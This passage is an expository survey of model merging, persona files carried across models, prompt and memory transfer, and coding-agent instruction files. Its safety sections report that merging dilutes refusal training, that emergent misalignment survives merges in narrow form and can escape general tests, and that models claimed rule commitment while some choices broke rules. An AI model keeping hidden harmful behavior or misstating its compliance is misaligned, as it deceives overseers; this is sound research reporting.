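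Yadav and colleagues tested this on T5-large, a language model from Google. Separate specialist models scored 88.8 on average, a TIES merge of them scored 74.4, and a plain average of their parameters scored 59.6. On the smaller T5-base, however, adding the task vectors scored higher than TIES when neither method was tuned (73.2 against 69.7). The DARE method sets a random share of each parent's changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Developers often combine it with TIES.

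### Evolutionary search for merge recipes

By early 2024, merged models made by enthusiasts dominated a widely used ranking of open language models. The enthusiasts mostly chose parents and settings by trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI replaced this with an automatic search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024).

In this search, each merge recipe is a short list of numbers that set how strongly each parent counts and what share of its changes from the base model to keep. An algorithm called CMA-ES generates a batch of random recipes, builds and tests the merged models, and generates the next batch around the recipes that did best. Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 such trials using a Japanese language model and two English mathematics models as parents, all fine-tuned from the same base.

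The merged model scored 52.0 percent on Japanese mathematics problems that the search had not used, compared with 30.0 percent for the best parent. Merging the same parents with standard settings instead of evolved ones scored 35.2 percent using DARE and TIES together, and 4.4 percent using TIES alone. The evolved strengths of the three parents added up to nearly 2, compared with 1 for an average. The search had found that amplifying the parents' changes worked better than averaging them.

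Akiba and colleagues also built a model from whole layers of two parents without changing any weights. The search chose which layers to use and in what order, and the resulting model scored 36.4 percent. Each layer was an exact copy, but some received input from layers they had not been trained with, so the search also had to find scaling factors for the signals between layers. In the best model, which combined both approaches and scored 55.2 percent, removing this scaling lowered performance by more than 20 percent.

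The search for mixing recipes selected among recipes but kept the parent models fixed. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, let the merged models become parents. Their method picks a random point in the list of weights and a mixing ratio w. The child mixes its parents in the ratio w before that point and 1 − w after it. If w is 0 or 1, each weight comes from only one parent, much as a chromosome can carry one grandparent's genes up to some point and the other's after it.

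The method also chooses a second parent that does well on examples where the first does badly. To keep the population varied, it limits the total credit models can earn from any one example, so a model gains more by solving examples that few others solve. In an ordinary genetic algorithm without this limit, crossover sped up improvement at first but then caused it to stall at a worse result, because combining models had made them too similar.

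### Merging in 2026

Developers still use evolutionary merging. *EvoGM* (2026) describes a system in which the best merged models of one round become the parents of the next. *Model Merging* (2026) presents MERGE³, a search method that needs less computation. It combined a mathematics model separately with Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese models, and the merged models beat both parents by 10 to 20 percent on translated mathematics problems.

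It is also common to merge checkpoints, which are snapshots of a single training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on later ones. *MergeMix* (2026) averaged 16 checkpoints to form its final model. It also merged single-subject models in various proportions to find a good mixture of training data. Averaging checkpoints doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested several such merges and found none uniformly better, and the released model is an unmerged checkpoint.

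Checkpoints from the end of a training run are nearly the same, so averaging them mostly removes noise. Specialized models are harder to merge. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and the Thai language, describes merging them as taking a weighted average of their changes to a common base model.

The right proportions for a merge can be hard to guess. In a run recorded in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a 25:75 merge of two models solved 12 of 50 test tasks, while a 30:70 merge solved only 5. With so few tasks, chance may account for part of the gap.

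### Blending inheritance

In 1867, before biologists knew of Gregor Mendel's work, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory. He argued that if offspring are a blend of their parents, a rare useful trait halves in strength every time its bearer mates with an ordinary partner, and soon disappears before selection can establish it. Mendel's experiments pointed instead to particulate inheritance, in which a gene passes to a given offspring whole or not at all.

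The biologist Gilestro argues in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) that averaging models brings back Jenkin's problem. A weight change found in only one of N parents shrinks to 1/N of its size in the average.

Gilestro also proves a related result for averaging models' outputs. Suppose each of two parents has a 10 percent chance of having kept a rare item of knowledge, and a parent with the item produces it in 0.2 percent of its output. A child trained on the output of one randomly chosen parent has a 10 percent chance of learning from a source with the item. Averaging the parents' outputs nearly doubles that chance but usually halves the item's share to 0.1 percent. The expected share is 0.02 percent either way, and for items rare enough, the chance of reaching the child's training data is also the same. Extra parents therefore don't protect rare items from being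 lost. They would help if the child could take each item from the parent that produces it most often, but that requires some way to identify that parent.

The proof doesn't apply directly to merging weights, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. Gilestro therefore tested real merges. Each merge combined three LoRA adapters for the same Qwen2.5 model, one trained on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic.

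The merged model built on a base of 0.5 billion parameters answered 65% of all questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist, averaged over five repetitions. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 87% and 81%, and the merged model scored higher in all three repetitions. At the smaller size, only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. The results were similar for SmolLM2, a model from a different laboratory (66% against 61%).

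Biologists call the corresponding advantage of sexual reproduction the Fisher–Muller effect. Sexual reproduction can combine two useful mutations that arose in different individuals in one offspring, whereas in an asexual population a single lineage has to acquire both itself.

Averaging lost its advantage over the best specialist when Gilestro made the tasks harder. At 7 billion parameters, the averaged model and the best specialist both scored 0.41. Routing, which keeps all three specialists intact and sends each question to the one trained for it, scored 0.50. On SmolLM2, routing scored 0.33, while averaging scored 0.17, which was lower than the best specialist's score.

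Gilestro explains that averaging does little harm when the base model can already nearly do the tasks, as the 7-billion-parameter model could with most of the easy ones. But when a skill depends on what a specialist learned, diluting the specialist's weights destroys much of that skill. Gilestro uses "headroom" to mean the gap between the averaged model's score and what the specialists could achieve together, and found that neither model size nor task difficulty alone predicted the benefit of routing.

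### What makes two parents incompatible

Two parents may merge badly because their weights have moved far apart, or because they have learned contradictory ways of answering the same questions. Gilestro distinguished these causes, first in small image classifiers. Two networks trained from different random starts on the same labels had an error barrier, meaning that the network made by averaging their weights made more errors than they did. Matching up their units reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001. When the networks were trained on conflicting labels, so that the same image had different correct answers, matching barely reduced the barrier (from 0.502 to 0.497), and the averaged network was useless.

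In these experiments, training the parents further apart did not harm the merged model when what they learned did not conflict. Two copies of one network, each trained on categories that the other lacked, scored about 0.50 alone. Averaging their parameters gave a model that scored 0.955, even after the copies had trained separately for 6.4 times as long as the original training. For language models trained on unrelated tasks, extending the training from 1 to 12 passes through the data raised the merged model's score from 0.76 to 0.95.

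Other researchers have found that training the parents for a long time harms merging. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the effect of training length depends closely on the merging method, which may explain part of the disagreement.

To test whether developers could predict damage before merging, Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists. Some pairs learned contradictory conventions for the same prompts, such as sorting a list in opposite directions when the question didn't specify one. Others shared training data without contradictions, or trained for different lengths of time on separate tasks. Gilestro measured damage as the gap between the merged model's accuracy and the accuracy of using the parent trained for each task.

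How often the parents gave different answers to the same questions predicted the damage from merging moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated). Comparing the parents' weights did not detectably predict the damage. The angle between the parents' weight changes had looked like the best predictor in an earlier set of pairs, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fell to 0.03 once Gilestro added pairs that shared training data without conflicting. The angle had reflected shared data, which always came with conflict in the earlier set.

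With only 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant. The experiments on conflicting labels strengthen the case for questioning the parents, because they changed the conflict directly instead of relying on a correlation.

### Six generations of merging

Gilestro also followed merging over several generations, using three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In each generation, every lineage copied its parent's adapter and trained the copy on one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The training data included 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of older ones. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so merging could give a lineage skills it hadn't yet learned early on, but not by the end, when all three had learned the same six.

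The groups differed only in their rules for merging. The table gives each group's average accuracy over all six skills after six generations.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if a merged child beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge at first, then stop after an early generation | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
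| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that had to merge with one another kept pace with the unmerged ones for three generations, reaching 0.65, and then collapsed. Lineages that could refuse to merge led the unmerged ones 0.68 to 0.60 early on, but later lost that lead. They refused 44 percent of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the last. Replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation didn't change the final ranking.

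Merging with an ancestor did much better than merging with a contemporary, because an ancestor shares the lineage's conventions and lacks only its most recent skills. Gilestro compares this to a seed bank, which lets plants breed with earlier generations. Even so, forced merging with an ancestor did much worse than never merging.

Two of the six skills required different answer formats for the same sort of two-way choice, "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. When Gilestro moved both skills to the last two generations, the collapse still began in the fourth, before the conflict was introduced, so the conflict doesn't explain the timing. The age of the adapters or the number of skills they held could be responsible, but the two rose together in every version of the experiment. The experiment had three repetitions on one small base model, so it shows that repeated merging can fail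 badly but not how often it would.

### Is merging recombination?

In sexual reproduction, a child receives one copy of each gene from each parent and later passes on one of the two copies intact, so a hidden trait can skip a generation and return at full strength. Averaging weights instead dilutes a change that only one parent has. In the worked example, A's change of 0.4 to the first weight becomes 0.2 in the averaged child, and 0.1 after that child is averaged with an unrelated model. No further averaging among the descendants can restore the original 0.4.

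Averaging also reduces variation, which natural selection needs. If the changes in two parents are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/2. A population that reproduced only by averaging random pairs would lose half its variation each generation, leaving about 0.1 percent after ten generations. For a similar reason, Abrantes and colleagues had to add a mechanism to preserve variety.

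However, Jenkin's problem is less serious for models than it would be for animals, because the parent's file still exists and a developer can go back to it. Scaling can also reverse the dilution, as at λ = 1 in the example, and the recipes that Akiba and colleagues evolved used some of this amplification. New training also adds variation, unlike random mating between animals.

Some merging methods come closer to passing on whole units. TIES can take the change to a single weight from one parent, methods that use a split point can take a long stretch of weights, and stacking takes entire layers. But these units differ from gene versions, which can often produce a recognizable effect in many different individuals. A single weight has almost no effect by itself, and a layer depends on its neighbors. Routing preserves complete skills, but it keeps all the parents running instead of producing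 one child.

Gilestro proposes that the unit of inheritance in a population of models is a convention for answering a class of questions, and that two rival conventions resemble two versions of one gene. The proposal fits the pattern of failed merges, but the merged models didn't reliably inherit either convention whole. In the list-sorting experiment, merged models whose parents fully conflicted scored 0.02 to 0.16 on the disputed questions, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25. Averaging two sets of weights is therefore better described as blending than as genetic recombination, although it can combine separate skills as recombination does.

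### Safety behavior and unwanted traits

Safety training changes a model's weights, so merging can dilute it. The simplest case is averaging a safety-trained model with its own base model from before that training. This matches the earlier equation for imperfect inheritance, with every weight moving toward its value in the base model.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of base weights increased, scores on a test of how well models avoid toxic text fell and then leveled off near those of the base models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. The paper concludes that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base alone. Its tests are consistent with that but don't prove it, because merged models can behave in ways that neither parent does.

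Merging two safety-trained models can also go wrong. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm and another to refuse harmful prompts disguised in various ways. The first graded 77.0 percent of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88.0 percent of the disguised prompts. The researchers then merged the two in equal parts by four standard methods. The merged models refused 81 to 85 percent of the disguised prompts but graded at most 12.9 percent of prompts correctly. They also refused more harmless requests than the original Gemma did.

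The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so they didn't point in opposite directions. The refuser's vector was four to five times larger in every layer, partly because the refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000. TIES favors larger changes, and it kept the refuser's sign in 73.5 percent of the cases where the two signs conflicted.

The imbalance in size can't be the whole explanation. Choudhary and colleagues reduced it by training a new refuser on only 9,000 examples, but with three of the four merging methods, the merged models still graded no more than 10.5 percent of prompts correctly. The model merged with the fourth method, DARE with TIES, reached 20.0 percent, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2 percent.

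Gilestro's findings suggest a further cause, which Choudhary and colleagues did not test. The parents had learned incompatible responses to harmful prompts, one giving a grade and the other refusing. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25 percent of the time, so scores far below that suggest that the merged models often gave no grade at all.

Merging can also dilute unwanted traits, depending on the other parent. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Both parents were broadly misaligned, and an equal merge kept 95 percent of this general misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B and 92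 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. When the second parent was harmless, an equal merge kept 1 percent and 0 percent, respectively.

In these merges, general misalignment was not proportional to the misaligned parent's share of the weights. The merge with the harmless partner kept half of the misaligned parent's weight change but almost none of its general misalignment. In Qwen2.5-14B, about half of the misalignment remained when the harmless partner made up a quarter of the mixture. The merging method also mattered. When the harmless partner made up a tenth of the mixture, simple mixing kept 85 percent of the general misalignment and TIES kept 48 percent, although TIES is meant to protect what each parent learned. TIES also removed more of the medical behavior that the training had taught directly.

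The general misalignment usually disappeared before the narrow behavior did. When the harmless partner made up 40 percent of the merge, the medical version of Qwen2.5-14B kept 10 percent of its general misalignment but 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who merges a suspicious model with harmless ones and tests the result only with general questions could therefore conclude that the problem is gone while the model still gives dangerous medical answers.

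Merging can also fail to produce an ability that joint training would create. Zhou and Rodolà studied models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. In 23.7 percent of cases, a model trained on two such tasks together recovered a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. Nobody had trained it to recover hidden words. Models trained on either task alone recovered the word in at most 9.5 percent of cases, and merges of those models did so in 6.2 to 12.6 percent.

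The explanation is partly geometric. Every weighted sum of two task vectors lies in the plane they define, and for one model family the best such sum reproduced only 37 percent of the jointly trained model's change from the base model, measured by squared length. The missing part had no effect when the researchers added it alone to the base model, but as they added more of it to the best weighted sum, the ability to recover secret words rose almost linearly.

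## One persona file loaded onto three different models

A weight file determines what a network computes, but a system prompt or persona file is only part of the network's input. Many people who run AI agents still treat the prompt or persona file as the agent itself and keep it when they replace the model.

### Keeping the files and changing the model

OpenClaw is an open-source program for talking to an AI agent through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. According to its documentation, a file called SOUL.md holds the agent's tone, opinions, humor and bluntness. Operating rules go in AGENTS.md, a kind of file that developers also copy between software projects. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* recommends backing up these files, which don't include the model, so that the owner can later restore the assistant's "mind". *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab at Northeastern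 University, introduces agents that use the same set of files, some with Anthropic's Claude and others with Kimi K2.5.

Other companies advertise switching models as a feature. Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, tells users that agents keep their memory and tools when the model changes. Letta's *Models* adds that users can switch mid-conversation, though it advises beginners to use a large model because weaker ones can make an agent behave unexpectedly. A persona can also move to another program. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes a tool that moves an OpenClaw persona file into Hermes Agent, a rival.

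A model may not receive an exact copy of the persona file. Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* explains that Hermes puts the text of SOUL.md at the start of the system prompt and adds no words around it. But Hermes first scans the file for malicious instructions and cuts it if it is too long. OpenClaw's default limit is 20,000 characters per file. Hermes may also skip SOUL.md when an agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, in which case the helper gets a built-in default identity instead of the persona.

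### The same text on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether keeping the files keeps the behavior. They describe an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

The agent is A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model and Σ is the text the operator supplies, such as a persona, memories and standing rules. P is the protocol, meaning the task, scenario and prompt format. Replacing the model gives A′ = (M′, Σ, P). The agent has drifted if A′ differs from A more than separate runs of A differ from each other.

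The three models were GLM-5.3-Flash, Google's Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The persona described a company assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and pressure as a signal rather than a command. The memory consisted of three short entries in which the assistant resisted pressure to cut corners, for example by refusing a manager's request to skip a verification step. All three models received the same entries, which didn't come from any model's real history.

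The test questions came from PACT, a benchmark that checks whether workplace assistants follow rules under pressure. The researchers took one scenario from each of 12 regulated fields. They combined each with four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a demanding manager, and an argument that the rule doesn't apply) and two versions of the instructions, which gave 96 items. In each run, they first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The model then chose an option in the scenario, and chose again after someone challenged its decision. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

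Each model ran under four conditions:

- with the persona and memory
- with the same text again in a fresh session
- without the persona and memory, but still with PACT's own description of the role and rules
- with an added note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not

The study ran every item five times, for a total of 5,760 runs. The table gives the share of final choices that complied, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the effect of the file. The rates without the file for DeepSeek and GLM are calculated from the published effects.

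| Model | Without the file | With the file | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

With the file loaded, Gemma's compliance rate was 3.3 points higher than GLM's and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was not. Running the same model again changed its rate by at most 0.8 points.

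The file's effect depended on the model that loaded it, and Gemma moved from last place to first. Sharing a persona didn't make the models more alike. The highest and lowest rates were 2.8 points apart without the file and 3.3 points apart with it. The file clearly affected Gemma more than GLM, because the two intervals don't overlap. The evidence that it affected Gemma more than DeepSeek is weaker.

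In Kang and colleagues' control runs, GLM and DeepSeek behaved almost identically without the file, and the file had no detectable effect on either. The small difference between the two models is therefore not evidence of inheritance, although Kang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that external text can carry an agent's identity between some pairs of models.

The three models were indistinguishable in their stated commitment to the rules, which scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run, with or without the file, and averaged between 4.90 and 4.98 with it. Yet with the file loaded, 2.9 percent of Gemma's final choices, 5.5 percent of DeepSeek's and 6.2 percent of GLM's broke the rules. An operator who installed a new model and asked whether it would follow company policy would therefore notice no change. The question was general, and the researchers point out that asking about the specific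 policy might have revealed differences between the models. The added note about unchanged identity made no significant difference to any model's compliance.

### Does the file or the model dominate?

Kang and colleagues propose a test for any move from an old model to a new one. The file dominates if the new model with the file behaves more like the old model with the file than like itself without it, and the model dominates if the reverse is true. For compliance rates, the test compares the gap between the two models when both have the file to the change the file causes in the new model.

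| Move | Gap between models | Effect of file on new model | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM to Gemma | 3.3 | 5.8 | File |
| DeepSeek to Gemma | 2.5 | 5.8 | File |
| GLM to DeepSeek | 0.7 | 1.2 | File |
| Gemma to DeepSeek | 2.5 | 1.2 | Model |
| Gemma to GLM | 3.3 | 0.2 | Model |
| DeepSeek to GLM | 0.7 | 0.2 | Model |

The published rates thus split the six moves evenly, and the outcome depends mostly on how strongly the new model responds to the file.

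"Dominant" can mislead here. Without the file, Gemma complied 2.6 points less often than GLM did with it, and loading the file raised Gemma to 3.3 points above GLM. Gemma was therefore slightly closer to the old GLM agent without the file, yet under the test this result counts as the file carrying the behavior across. The result for GLM to DeepSeek means even less, because both numbers are within the noise.

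The persona is also a poor test of inheritance because little in it is arbitrary. It asks for rule-following, which all three models already showed in more than 90 percent of runs, leaving little room for improvement. OpenClaw's suggested rule against opening a reply with "Great question" would be more informative, since it is easy to count how often each model obeys it. The null results for GLM and DeepSeek therefore don't show that these models ignore persona files in general.

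The differences between models are also small in absolute terms. With 480 runs per model and condition, 3.3 points is about 16 runs, and all the items came from 12 scenarios. Kang and colleagues tested only one persona and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The interval for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek starts at 0.1 points, so even a mild correction would probably make that difference nonsignificant, though the evidence for the file's effect on Gemma is much stronger.

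It is less clear which part of the text helped Gemma. The gain was largest, at 10.0 points, when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, and the researchers suggest that the memories of resisting pressure may have helped. But one of the three memories describes refusing a manager, and the gain was smallest, at 2.5 points, when the pressure came from a manager. Each of these rates is based on 120 runs, so the pattern may be partly chance.

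### Prompts tuned for another model

As well as moving personas written for no particular model, operators tune prompts until one model performs well and then reuse them on that model's successor. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reuse with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. An automatic optimizer rewrote the system prompt for each model in response to that model's mistakes, and the researchers then gave every model the prompts optimized for the other ten.

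The borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average. The models answered 90.4 percent of the questions the same way as they had under their original prompts. How well a prompt worked also depended on the direction of the move, so good results from model A to model B didn't imply good results from B to A.

In the same experiment, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. The average score was 0.385 under the original prompt. It rose to 0.480 when all the models had the same new prompt and to 0.479 when each had its own separately optimized prompt, so the identical wording can't have caused the increase. The researchers also compared how a new prompt shifted each answer, and one model's shifts predicted another's with a score of only 0.092.

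Another test measured whether a prompt optimized for one model moves a second model's answers toward those of the first. The correlation was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-14B, near zero for GPT-4o and −0.09 for Llama 3.1-8B. Part of the 0.71 may be an artifact, because the calculation subtracts the second model's original score from both quantities it compares. A prompt that only removed oddities in that model's original answers would therefore produce a positive correlation, whichever model it was optimized for.

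Other prompts have transferred much better. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with 1,749 characters of worked examples that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six models, they deleted as much as they could while the model still gave the right formulas, then gave the shortened prompt to the other five models. At the least random setting, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, which matched the required content 78.1 percent of the time on average. At a more random setting, 28 combinations did, and the average match was 75.1 percent.

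The failures show how a prompt can depend on one model. The version shortened to about 63 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B didn't work on any other model. Under the more random setting, the procedure stopped at about 97 tokens for the same model, and that version worked on all five others with 93.4 percent accuracy. A heavily cut prompt relies on the model to fill in what is missing, and another model may fill in something different. Alfageeh and colleagues also found that a model's own shortened prompt isn't always the best one for it. Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.8 percent with its own prompt and 100 percent with the prompts of three other models.

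Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, had similar success with prompts for creative writing. They searched for ten system prompts that would make the small Qwen3-1.7B give more varied and less typical answers. One was an instruction to pick a different stakeholder and let that person's concerns shape the reply. The researchers then used all ten unchanged on two larger Qwen models. An AI judge rated the results from 1 to 5.

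| Model | Gain in diversity | Gain in novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (original) | +2.29 | +2.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.62 | +2.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.28 | +2.09 |

The prompts worked on all three models, but their effect on diversity was twice as large on one of the bigger models as on the other. Prompts also transferred unevenly between model families. On the small Qwen model, prompts found on Llama or Mistral increased diversity only 64 to 67 percent as much as prompts found on that model.

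The studies define success differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. Chen and colleagues measured novelty against each model's own ordinary answers, so two models could respond to the same prompt with different stories and both score well, if each story differed from that model's usual ones. Success was harder to achieve with the reading prompts, because they had to correct one model's particular mistakes, and other models made different ones. The programming task required a specific output, but the worked examples showed most of it.

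Prompts therefore seem to transfer when the text specifies the behavior, or when many different responses would count as following the prompt. No experiment has varied these two factors separately, though the two shortened prompts for Qwen2.5-32B come close to isolating the first. Kang and colleagues' persona met neither condition. It gave general principles but didn't specify which option they supported in a given scenario, and only choices on a set list counted as compliant in each scenario.

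Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers shifted. They covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a version with further training.

Further training alone changed a persona's effects. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. A persona could therefore behave differently even after an operator upgrades within the same model family.

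Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict how the trained models would respond. Multiplying a model's persona effects from before the training by a single number accounted for 62 to 79 percent of the total squared size of its effects afterward. Using another trained model's effects accounted for a median of 47 percent. A model's earlier version therefore predicted its response to a persona better than an unrelated model given the same text did.

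### Memory that one model wrote and another reads

Agents also keep records of past work, which a new model usually inherits along with the persona. Kang and colleagues gave all models the same invented text as memory, while Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had the models write their own. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each processed 48 invented histories and stored what they considered important, either as free-form notes or as records with fixed fields. Each model then answered 160 questions about each history, using both its own stored memories and the other model's. The answers were random codes, so the models could not have known them from training.

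| Format and reader | Llama wrote | Qwen wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, Llama reading | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes, Qwen reading | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Fixed records, Llama reading | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records, Qwen reading | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. These differences came mainly from what the notes contained, rather than from the models misreading each other's notes. The two models scored nearly the same when they read Qwen's notes, and only 3.7 points apart when they read Llama's. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed for the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5 percent. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the accuracy lost by using notes to the writing stage. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help.

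When the records had a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model wrote them. The format specified the fields and relations, so the models only had to fill in the values, and nearly all the remaining difference came from the model reading the records. This shows that a fixed format can remove the writing model's influence. It doesn't show that structured memory is better in general, because Goyal and Ray designed the records for this task and also gave the models a different way of looking things up in them.

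Changing the model can also interfere with memory stored as numbers. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a portable memory system that had to combine one model's word fragments into units the next model could use. Even then, replacing the model changed how the system interpreted and added to its history.

### When the text changes too

When nobody edits a persona file, the text is copied exactly, but each model reconstructs the behavior from it anew. This differs from a chain of people retelling a story because every new model reads the original text. Suppose an operator replaces GLM with Gemma and then Gemma with DeepSeek. Gemma's stricter rule-following isn't recorded in the file, so DeepSeek doesn't inherit it, and reinstalling GLM brings back the first agent. Any differences in how the models interpret the persona therefore don't accumulate. For the same reason, selection can't build on a useful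 interpretation unless someone writes it into the file or trains it into a model's weights.

Agents can also rewrite their own persona files. OpenClaw's documentation includes a prompt that tells an agent to rewrite its SOUL.md with stronger opinions and fewer corporate-sounding rules. The agents at Bau Lab update their own memory files, and one of them, Flux, began from a conversation with another agent instead of a person's instructions. When a model rewrites the file, its interpretation becomes part of the text that the next model receives, and anything it leaves out may be permanently lost. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, which covered 48 histories, rewriting the inherited notes without the original history never restored 90 percent of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. With access to the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of the 48.

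## How instruction files spread across 22,854 code repositories

An owner can keep one persona file while changing the model that reads it. Coding agents load a similar file that could spread much further, because anyone can copy it from a public software project into their own. The most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Both are plain text, and agent programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load one or the other at the start of each session. A typical file lists the commands that build and test the software, describes how the code is organized and sets rules for changing it. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a 21-line file for a bioinformatics library with a 329-line file for an agent-development project.

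Developers already copy a related kind of file on a large scale. A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which holds instructions for one kind of task, such as making an animated GIF. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 of these files from public repositories (projects' files and their history of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The files contained 1,877,981 distinct texts, so 50.5 percent of them repeated another file byte for byte. Instructions for creating a GIF are equally useful in any project, but one project's test commands may be useless in another.

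### The census

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for the two files in popular, active projects. On October 16, 2026, GitHub's search returned 22,854 repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Zarzycki left out archived projects and forks. A fork starts as a copy of another repository, so including forks would have added many identical files that provide little evidence of how instructions spread.

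At least one of the two files appeared in the main folder of 6,006 repositories, or 26.3 percent. The share rose from 23.2 percent in the least popular group to 59.6 percent among the 89 repositories with more than 100,000 stars.

Of the 2,388 repositories with both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that did little more than direct the agent to AGENTS.md. Zarzycki combined each repository's files into one "instruction set", so duplication within a repository doesn't count as copying between repositories.

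Claude models then divided the files into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction, and classified them. On average, 52.6 percent of a repository's statements were rules. A human reviewer accepted the boundaries of 55 of 60 sampled statements but agreed with the models about their subject area at most half the time. The evidence about where the text came from relies on matching passages and edit histories, so it doesn't depend on that classification.

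### Traces of a shared origin

Zarzycki looked for four signs that some of an instruction set's text came from elsewhere. Of the 5,998 sets that had text, 19.4 percent had at least one sign, and some had several.

| Trace | What counted | Sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator signature | A standard opening line or set of headings from a tool that drafts the file | 948 | 15.8% |
| Shared paragraph | At least 80 characters, word for word, in files of at least two other owners | 205 | 3.4% |
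| Inserted block | Text between markers that a software tool writes | 93 | 1.6% |
| Near-duplicate | Estimated overlap of at least 0.8 with another owner's file, where 1 is complete overlap | 60 | 1.0% |

The generators are commands, usually called /init, that make an agent read a project and draft an instruction file for it. Claude Code's standard opening line appeared word for word in 692 sets. Codex's command leaves only recognizable headings, and other generators leave nothing recognizable, so the 15.8 percent mostly measures the use of Claude Code's command. The share was lower among the most popular projects (9.4 percent) than among the least popular (17.1 percent).

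The inserted blocks are exact copies, but each comes from a tool rather than from another project. Next.js, a framework for building websites, had added a block to 44 sets. This block warns the model that the framework may have changed since the model was trained.

Shared paragraphs are better evidence that text moves between projects, but about half of the sets with a shared paragraph also had a generator signature or an inserted block. Excluding those leaves 104 sets, or 1.7 percent, and 32 of them contained the same behavioral guidelines for coding agents. Even these projects may have taken the text from a common source rather than from one another.

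Zarzycki also checked which files were first added in a commit (a saved set of changes) that carried a coding agent's signature. Among the 5,942 sets with a usable history, 17.7 percent were, and 33.1 percent had either the signature or one of the four traces. The signature shows that an agent took part in the commit but not which words it wrote.

### Common sources instead of parents

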